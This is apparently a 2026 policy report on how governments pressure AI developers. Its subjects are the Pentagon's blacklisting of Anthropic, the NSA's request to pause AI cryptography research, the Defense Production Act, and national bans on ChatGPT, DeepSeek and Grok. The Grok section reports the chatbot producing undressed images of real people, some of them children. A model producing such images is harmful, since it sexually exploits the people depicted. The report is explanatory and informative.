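On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief, arguing that developers cannot keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No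 decision had been reported by early December.

Congress may narrow the power first. A defence bill for next year would bar the government from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Why a blacklist costs more than a contract

Cancelling a contract ends one customer's payments, but a blacklist also affects that customer's other suppliers. An aircraft maker might use Claude to write software for both a fighter and an airliner. Under the designation now in force, it has to stop using Claude on the fighter. Hegseth's boycott would have made it drop Claude for the airliner too. Even the narrower rule may push a company to switch completely, because it is expensive to run two AI systems and prove that nobody used the wrong one on military work.

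The boycott could have threatened Anthropic's ability to operate. Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least 10% of the company, and both sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have forced Amazon to stop selling Anthropic computing power or give up its Pentagon business.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the blacklist would have cost the company at least ten times the contract's ceiling. Anthropic had a strong incentive to estimate high, but the government did not rebut the figure.

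Some customers reacted before any court ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched from Claude to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which has nothing to do with defence. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and said their members did not know what the rules required if Claude had already helped write a product they sold.

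Lin's March order eased this problem for a time, but the September ruling revived it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to put contractors at risk. A contractor that keeps using Claude on Pentagon work may now be breaking its contract. Under the 2018 law, a designation can also prompt a council of federal agencies to consider excluding a supplier from the whole government. That has not happened, and civilian agencies may still buy from Anthropic.

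The damage is not visible in the company's total sales. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation, and by about 47% in the third. Those rates imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but no evidence links the slowdown to the Pentagon, and the June export order had taken Anthropic's newest models offline just before the quarter began.

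Anthropic still says the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business. It could have lost those orders even as its sales rose from $4.7 billion to $17 billion in six months, since sales might otherwise have risen further. Lin's order also shielded the company from the boycott and the government-wide ban for almost the whole period, so the sales figures do not show what the full blacklist would have done.

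The blacklist therefore harmed Anthropic, but the Pentagon did not get what it wanted, because Anthropic kept both limits on the use of its models. The measures may have had more effect on other developers, which now know they could face the same treatment if they refuse publicly. Lin's ruling cites 38 employees of major AI companies who warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

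### The military's dependence on Claude

The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, which he called unnecessary. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, which would mean the military was still relying on Claude after Trump's order.

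The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, and contractors had built their tools around those models. A substitute needs security approval, which took 18 months when the Pentagon vetted Anthropic as a company. Engineers then have to connect the new model to existing systems and check that it gives usable answers, since two models can respond differently to the same instructions. Hegseth's six-month transition period is the best public evidence of how long officials thought this would take.

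This dependence gave Anthropic less power than it might seem. The company can cut off a customer who uses Claude over the internet, but on the military's classified systems it cannot see what users ask, enforce its terms or shut the model down. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in one that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Anthropic could have refused to supply newer versions of Claude, but it offered to help with the transition.

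The Pentagon could also turn to other companies, and a single developer can insist on a limit only while its rivals' models are not good enough to replace its own. The Pentagon had given OpenAI an agreement with the same $200 million ceiling in June 2025, and Google and xAI similar ones in July. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a new deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safety terms OpenAI said it had obtained were "safety theater".

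By November the Pentagon appeared to have switched away from Claude for combat. Michael told CNBC that it no longer used the model for "war activities", though he left open whether it used Claude for anything else. If that is right, the dependence lasted months rather than years.

But the government needed Anthropic again almost immediately. In April, the press reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though the agency is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the government as a whole was handling. Lin took officials' continued interest in Mythos as evidence that they did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur.

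*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration is not entirely aligned on Anthropic, and that the Pentagon defended the blacklist in September after remarks by Lutnick. A developer can more easily wait out one department's threat when another is asking for its next model.

### Buying a share of the company

A government that wants more influence than a customer has could take an ownership stake in existing developers. This would be a milder version of the public-private partnership that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists. A shareholder can vote on directors, and a large one can often negotiate a board seat and early information about the company's plans.

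The United States has already done this in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake gave it little direct control. Earlier that year it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. A golden share carries special rights regardless of its price, and this one lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a model.

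Buying ordinary shares would be expensive. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so a tenth of the company would have cost roughly $150 billion, or 750 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. A golden share costs far less, but the government needs something to trade for it. With US Steel, it had the power to block the company's sale. No comparable transaction gives it leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI.

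Ownership would also give the government a financial interest in the models it may need to stop. If it had held a tenth of Anthropic in June, taking Fable 5 offline would have put part of its own investment at risk.

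## Government pressure on what developers research

Contracts and export orders apply to models that already exist. In 2026 the NSA tried to act earlier by asking developers to stop using their unreleased models to look for weaknesses in encryption, which keeps payments, medical records and private messages secret.

Officials can test a finished model they object to, but they have to guess what a line of research will produce, and most of what they know about it comes from the company doing the work. A company that expects a report to halt its research has a reason to report late or disclose less.

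A finding is also much harder to withdraw than a model. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because it controlled access to the weights. A method for breaking a code may fit on a few pages, and people who have understood it will still know it after it is withdrawn. Even learning that a weakness exists helps a rival, because the rival then knows the search is worth the computing time.

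### What the models found

Most encryption on the internet depends on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but working back from the product to the primes takes impractically long if the numbers are large enough. RSA, a widely used system, relies on this problem, and elliptic-curve systems rely on another. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them efficiently have failed.

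A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued replacements, known as post-quantum standards, in 2024. Governments and companies were still moving to them when AI models became good at this kind of mathematics.

At first the results came out openly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on July 28, described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the HAWK attack cut the estimated work of breaking the scheme's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million (2²⁶), and HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process the next day. Publication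 did no damage because no production system was affected, and it kept a weak design from becoming a standard.

Publishing weaknesses in systems already in use is more dangerous. VandeHei reports that the administration and the developers had been discussing encryption privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

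OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, but said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. That suggests the affected systems are older ones, such as RSA or elliptic curves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* notes that Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve.

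These findings are easy to confuse with four papers that Anthropic released on November 30, which concern lattices, the type of mathematics behind two of the new NIST standards. The main result is a quantum computing method that could solve some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only with keys far larger than anyone uses. At realistic key sizes, it is much slower than existing attacks.

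### The request to pause

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and keep any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* cites a Financial Times report that the request followed a discovery separate from the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid, though he too saw no immediate danger.

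Accounts differ on whether the companies complied. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It says the two companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

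Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report, took the statement as apparent confirmation that the companies were still running encryption tests. It relied on a sentence saying that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies attribute that view to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and a company can agree with it while pausing some of its own work. Better evidence is that the companies describe testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release as a current practice.

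An internal OpenAI message helps explain the disagreement. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* relays a report by The Information that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff to stop putting such problems to its models because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The work continued on a "need to know" basis. The Information published its report on November 30, three days before the Times revealed the NSA's request. It is unclear whether Chen was responding to the agency.

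If this report is accurate, OpenAI stopped most of its staff from doing the research but let a small group continue. One source could reasonably call that a pause and another could say the work continued. The arrangement is also close to what the NSA reportedly requested. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic and Google made similar arrangements.

### The public warning

The NSA also had to protect the systems the findings might affect, which was difficult to do in secret. On December 2 it told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and to isolate and monitor anything they could not fix immediately. VandeHei says the warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

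The government's messages that day seemed to conflict. The NSA called the companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", but a joint statement by the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the joint statement did not identify the affected systems or set any timelines.

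Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, explains that the two documents address different questions. Nobody can break strong encryption today, but foreign intelligence services are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a hospital upgrades its encryption in 2028, that protects the records it sends from then on, but not a record that a spy copied in 2026, which the patient may want kept private for another 40 years.

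Defenders had planned a slower move to post-quantum cryptography. In June, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directed federal agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Most organisations will find it hard to move that fast. One report cited by ITPro found that 27% of companies were on course to adopt the new protections in time.

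### Rules without an obvious enforcer

The NSA is also reportedly considering lasting rules for this kind of research. These could include security clearances for researchers, a first look at findings for the agency, and limits on users. No text is public, so it is unclear whether the limits on users would apply to staff, customers or both.

Requiring security clearances would exclude many foreign researchers at Anthropic and its competitors, because the US government normally grants clearances only to citizens. Seeing the findings first would help officials warn the owners of vulnerable systems before an attack becomes public. It would also reveal weaknesses to an agency that also breaks foreign codes and might prefer to exploit a weakness for a while before anyone repairs it.

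It is unclear who could enforce such rules. The NSA can instruct agencies that run national security systems, but it has no general authority over private research. The government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, which would not usually include a proof that a company found with its own model and money.

The Commerce Department may have the strongest existing power. Its export control list already covers products designed to break encryption and the technology for developing them, so an order about these findings would have a stronger legal basis than the order about access to Fable 5. Such an order could stop a company from sharing a method with a foreign government or, under the deemed-export rule, with its own foreign staff. But it would not stop American employees from continuing the research, and the rules generally exempt published information.

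For now, the NSA depends mainly on goodwill and on its informal influence over developers, including its vetting of unreleased models. That influence is weakest over university researchers, companies that don't want government business, and anyone running an open-weight model abroad.

### The case for a pause

The most practical reason to pause is to prevent theft, since no one can steal a method from a company that never finds it. VandeHei says some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that both developers were at about level three, or slightly below, on the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale. At that level, a company can withstand ordinary attacks but not state espionage.

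A pause, even a temporary one, could also give defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. If a complete attack on an old system arrived in 2031, after most important organisations had replaced that system, it would do far less harm than in 2027. A pause would help organisations that can upgrade within months, such as large technology companies, more than a water company that replaces its equipment every 20 years.

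The results could also be kept secret while research continues, but the lattice papers suggest that secrecy would not last long. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that Anthropic privately shared the findings with several cryptographers in November. Rumours of a devastating breakthrough soon spread. On November 29 Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of one paper's title, which is a string of characters computed from the title that lets anyone check a guess at it. By the next morning someone had worked out the title, and Anthropic published the papers that evening.

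The findings in this case were harmless, but the rumours still caused disruption. Freedom Bunker reports that bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell by as much as 22% on December 4 before Chen denied a false claim that OpenAI had proved P=BQP. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently do whatever quantum computers can.

### Objections to slowing the work

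*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography.

The 2026 findings support this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses independently, within months of each other, so a third developer with a similar model could probably do the same. The best Chinese models are some months behind, so a pause by American developers might give defenders several more months. That would help the fastest defenders but would not be long enough to finish a migration planned to last until 2030.

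Stopping the research would also leave defenders knowing less about the systems they are moving to. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of more than 20 cryptographers that formed during the lattice rumours, asked developers to publish both failed and successful attacks, and how much effort each took. A system that survives a determined attack by the best models deserves more trust than one that nobody has tried to break. One of Anthropic's lattice papers lowered confidence in the structured lattices behind two NIST standards, while the other three raised confidence in unstructured lattices.

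The timing makes this objection stronger. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones now. A flaw found in 2027 might delay a standards committee by a year, while the same flaw found in 2035 could mean replacing billions of devices again. Yet lattices were reportedly among the subjects that Chen told OpenAI's researchers not to ask the company's models about.

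Some critics distrust the NSA. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency had gotten a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a NIST standard, and security experts regard the flaw as a deliberate back door. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. An agency with that record has a motive to keep researchers from examining existing standards. There is no evidence that the NSA acted from this motive in 2026, and its advice to abandon the affected systems quickly makes that motive less likely.

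The best policy would probably separate research into attacks on current cryptography from research that tests its replacements, whereas a general pause on cryptography research would stop both. Developers have little reason to turn a known weakness in RSA or elliptic curves into a working attack while most of the internet still depends on them, because the weakness alone justifies an upgrade. But they should test the replacements as hard as they can and carefully disclose anything they find.

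### How the NSA lost its monopoly

The NSA had tried to contain cryptographic research before. Until the mid-1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes, and they did it in secret. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed with RSA.

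In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that scientists who discussed cryptography at an international meeting might break arms export laws. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers worried about Hellman's students, who had less protection than he did as a tenured professor, so Hellman presented their papers at a conference that October. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It lifted both within months, after public protests.

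These threats failed because the law behind them was weak and the researchers were well placed to resist. The Justice Department itself concluded in 1978 that using the arms rules to stop scientists from publishing their ideas would violate the First Amendment. Universities had lawyers and professors had tenure, and each attempt at secrecy drew more attention to the work.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. A study group of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors would decide whether to make them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. A number of researchers took part, since the review was a small burden and they could refuse the changes.

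In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected to publication. A copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer who disagreed with the decision, and he posted it to an internet discussion group, where thousands of people could read it.

### The export controls of the 1990s

Export controls gave the government a stronger hold over companies than it had over professors. American law treated encryption software as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could generally get permission to sell mass-market products abroad only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find one used by the Netscape browser, with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times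 as long.

Export controls on encryption worked for a time on large software companies, which needed licences and could not hide what they sold. Several sold products with strong encryption at home and weaker versions abroad. The controls worked badly on people who gave software away. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed PGP's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people in Europe scanned it to recreate the software.

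Foreign companies also sold the kinds of encryption that American companies could not export. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. By then online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, American companies were complaining about lost sales, and the courts had begun to treat source code as speech. The government had moved most encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of mass-market products with keys of any length after a technical review.

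In 2015, long after the policy ended, researchers showed that many web servers still accepted the weak keys and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

In 2026 the NSA deals with a few large companies that have federal customers and need enormous amounts of computing power, so it can enforce a request informally more easily than it could against hundreds of professors in 1977. But the agency now depends on those companies to learn what is possible, whereas in 1977 it was well ahead of the researchers it wanted to restrain.

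### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act might let a president turn some requests to developers into commands. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Under the Act, the president can require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and demand information from companies. In 2020 President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators for COVID-19 patients. The maximum fine for wilfully disobeying a priority order is only $10,000, but offenders can go to prison for up to a year, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

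In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden used the power to demand information. The order required companies to report their training of very large models, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The general threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any model was publicly known to have used at the time. Critics objected that a law about industrial production was a poor basis for overseeing a new technology. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

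A similar reporting requirement would suit the cryptography problem better than a pause. The research could continue, and officials would no longer depend on a company choosing to tell them what its models had found. The Act is much less suited to stopping research, because Congress designed it to get things made. A president might try to allocate a developer's computing power to defensive work, leaving less for other projects, but that would be an unusual and probably contested use of the law.

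In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which raised the question of whether the government can make a company alter a model. The Act clearly supports an order to serve the Pentagon before other customers, but it is less clear that the government can use it to force Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms or if the supplier doesn't provide the item, although the department can direct otherwise.

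An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would go further. Anthropic could argue that a model without those refusals is a new product, which it has never sold. It could also argue that forcing its engineers to teach a model answers they object to is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The government would reply that it was buying a tool and had no interest in anyone's opinions. No court has decided the question, because Hegseth chose the supply-chain-risk designation instead.

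Even a government that won in court would need the developer's skill. An inspector can count ventilators and check that they work, but would find it much harder to tell whether engineers who oppose an order have retrained a model well, or whether removing one kind of refusal has changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. The Pentagon would have been relying on unwilling engineers for a model it planned to use in war.

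## Bans and release rules outside the United States

The US government can threaten to make Anthropic retrain a model because American courts have jurisdiction over the company and its engineers. Italy, South Korea and Indonesia have users of the leading chatbots but not their developers. Even so, each has kept a foreign chatbot from some or all of its public for weeks, using laws written for other purposes, such as protecting privacy. The European Union now has legal powers over the models themselves. China has its own developers and requires them to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public.

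### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the failings the Garante found. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages.

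The Italian order restricted the processing of users' data, but ChatGPT can't answer a question without processing what the user types. OpenAI therefore blocked Italian internet addresses on March 31. If it had ignored the order, it could have faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on April 12, sets out what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. The company had to explain how it used data before people signed up, and ask them to declare their age. To train on users' data, it had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest" rather than its contract with them. People had to be able to object to this use, and to have false statements about them corrected or deleted. The company also had to run a media campaign and set up a proper age-verification system, but could do so later.

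ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, after four weeks. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, including an online form for opting out. The Garante said some of the new information also went to users outside Europe (ANSA, 2023).

These changes did not alter the model itself. An age gate that relies on users to report their own age is also weak, since a 12-year-old can enter a false birth year. But the opt-out form was a real improvement, and it was available to far more people than the Garante was responsible for.

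### A fine that came too late

The Garante continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. It also ordered a six-month information campaign, after finding that OpenAI had not carried out the one it demanded in 2023. On March 18, 2026, a Rome court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken privacy law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR, jurisdiction over a company with an office in the EU falls mainly to the regulator of the country where that office is. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act against it. In February 2024, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base. The Garante, Italy's regulator, sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The court held that the Garante should have handed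 over all of them, because it had not yet made a final decision when Ireland recognised the Dublin office.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, objects that the court never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there. The objection is persuasive, because if Ireland can't punish that conduct, no regulator can, and a company could launch first and open an office once a fine looked likely. There is no finding that OpenAI did this on purpose, and it set up its Irish company on March 24, 2023, before the Garante had issued any order (PPC Land, 2026).

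Italy's power to impose a quick ban largely survives the ruling. The court pointed out that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national regulator take urgent provisional measures. These can last up to three months, long enough to cover the four-week ban of 2023. The Garante could still appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which calls the annulled fine the only final GDPR decision on the period when generative AI reached the European public.

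### What the ban cost Italians

ChatGPT disappeared from Italy overnight but stayed available in neighbouring countries, which gave economists a natural experiment. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares how much an outcome changed in Italy with how much it changed elsewhere over the same days.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about half during the first two working days of Italy's ban, then recovered. These users showed no significant fall on three broader measures of activity, and users without an affiliation showed no significant change on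 any measure.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) later replaced that paper. It uses data on over 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison and covers four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer "issues", which are reported bugs or requests. Less experienced programmers' chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from around 23%, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's code was often wrong in early 2023 and beginners were slow to notice.

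A third study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates an immediate 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity. Together the studies suggest that the effect on programming was small or brief, though their estimates differ in direction. The early 50% figure is no longer a reliable estimate. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy, so none of these studies measures what programmers would lose without any AI.

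Many Italians looked for ways around the block, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points above Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimate for Italy without the ban, on a scale where 100 is the peak. The average increase over the whole week was about 21 points. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a user is, rose by roughly 10%. Searches don't show how many people succeeded, and many employers forbid such tools on work computers.

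Investors may also have reacted to the ban. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched Italian listed companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could most easily assist did about 9% worse on the stock market during the ban than less exposed ones. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

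The lost use of ChatGPT can hardly explain a fall of 9%. If a company is worth 15 years of profit, losing every cent of profit for four weeks should reduce its value by only about 0.5%:

(4 ÷ 52) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.005

Investors may have feared stricter regulation later, which would fit the fact that the shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Something else may also have hurt those companies that month. The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), omits the 9% figure and focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company, and forecasts became less accurate. This evidence is more convincing because both groups covered the same companies and only one had lost ChatGPT.

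### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

The Chinese developer DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission began an inspection, and DeepSeek admitted it had overlooked some Korean privacy rules. From 6 p.m. on February 15, Koreans could no longer download the app. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports that people who already had the app or used the website could still use the chatbot, though the commission urged them not to enter personal information.

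The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts and device data to Volcano Engine, a Beijing cloud company, and had transferred personal data to companies in China and the United States without consent. Its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts on April 10, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that the company had also added age checks.

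The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred and appoint a representative in South Korea. Under Korean law, a company that accepts such recommendations within 10 days has the same duties as under a formal order and must report what it has done (Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025)). Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days, with a privacy policy in Korean. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says the company had accepted the recommendations only in part.

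It is unclear how far this was a ban. Reuters wrote that the commission had suspended the downloads, while Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* describes the suspension as voluntary. The commission expected DeepSeek to decide when to return. As with OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6, nobody had to test the law. The suspension was also much milder than Italy's approach, since DeepSeek lost potential new users but could keep its existing ones.

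On January 30, 2025, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The Garante had used the same law against OpenAI in 2023, and OpenAI changed its product within four weeks. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026.

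### Grok in South-East Asia

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it often did. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok's developer, xAI, also owns X. On January 10, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week.

Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI two notices in early January. It concluded from the replies that the companies were relying mainly on users to report abuse, which helps only after an image has been created. All three countries restored access once the companies promised better safeguards. Indonesia's government did so conditionally and said it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

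| Country and service | Legal ground | Length | What the company changed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | EU privacy law | March 31 to April 28, 2023 | Privacy notice, opt-out form, age gate |
| Italy, DeepSeek | EU privacy law | From January 30, 2025; still in force in March 2026 | Nothing that satisfied the regulator |
| South Korea, DeepSeek (new downloads only) | Korean privacy law | February 15 to April 28, 2025 | No more prompts to Volcano Engine, age checks, policy in Korean |
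| Indonesia, Grok | Rules for online platforms | January 10 to February 1, 2026 | Written commitments on safeguards against misuse |
| Malaysia, Grok | Communications law | January 11 to 23, 2026 | Additional safety measures |
| Philippines, Grok | Cybercrime and child-protection law | Mid-January to January 21, 2026 | Promise to remove image-manipulation tools |

The three governments' blocks were not the only cause of the changes. X had limited image generation to paying users on January 9, before the first block. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then the British media regulator and California's attorney general had also opened investigations, and a possible penalty in either place probably worried xAI more than losing Indonesian users for a few weeks. The blocks did add to the pressure, and the three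 governments could refuse to lift them until they received commitments of their own.

Officials could check these commitments fairly easily. An inspector can upload a photograph, ask Grok to undress the person and see whether it does. It would be much harder to check that DeepSeek had deleted every stored prompt from a server in Beijing.

### Bans on government devices

Many headlines about countries "banning" DeepSeek referred to restrictions mainly on government use. On February 4, 2025, Australia's Home Affairs Department told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices and block reinstallation, but civil servants could still use DeepSeek on their private phones. Taiwan had announced a similar ban a few days earlier, which also covered public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure. Both governments cited national security.

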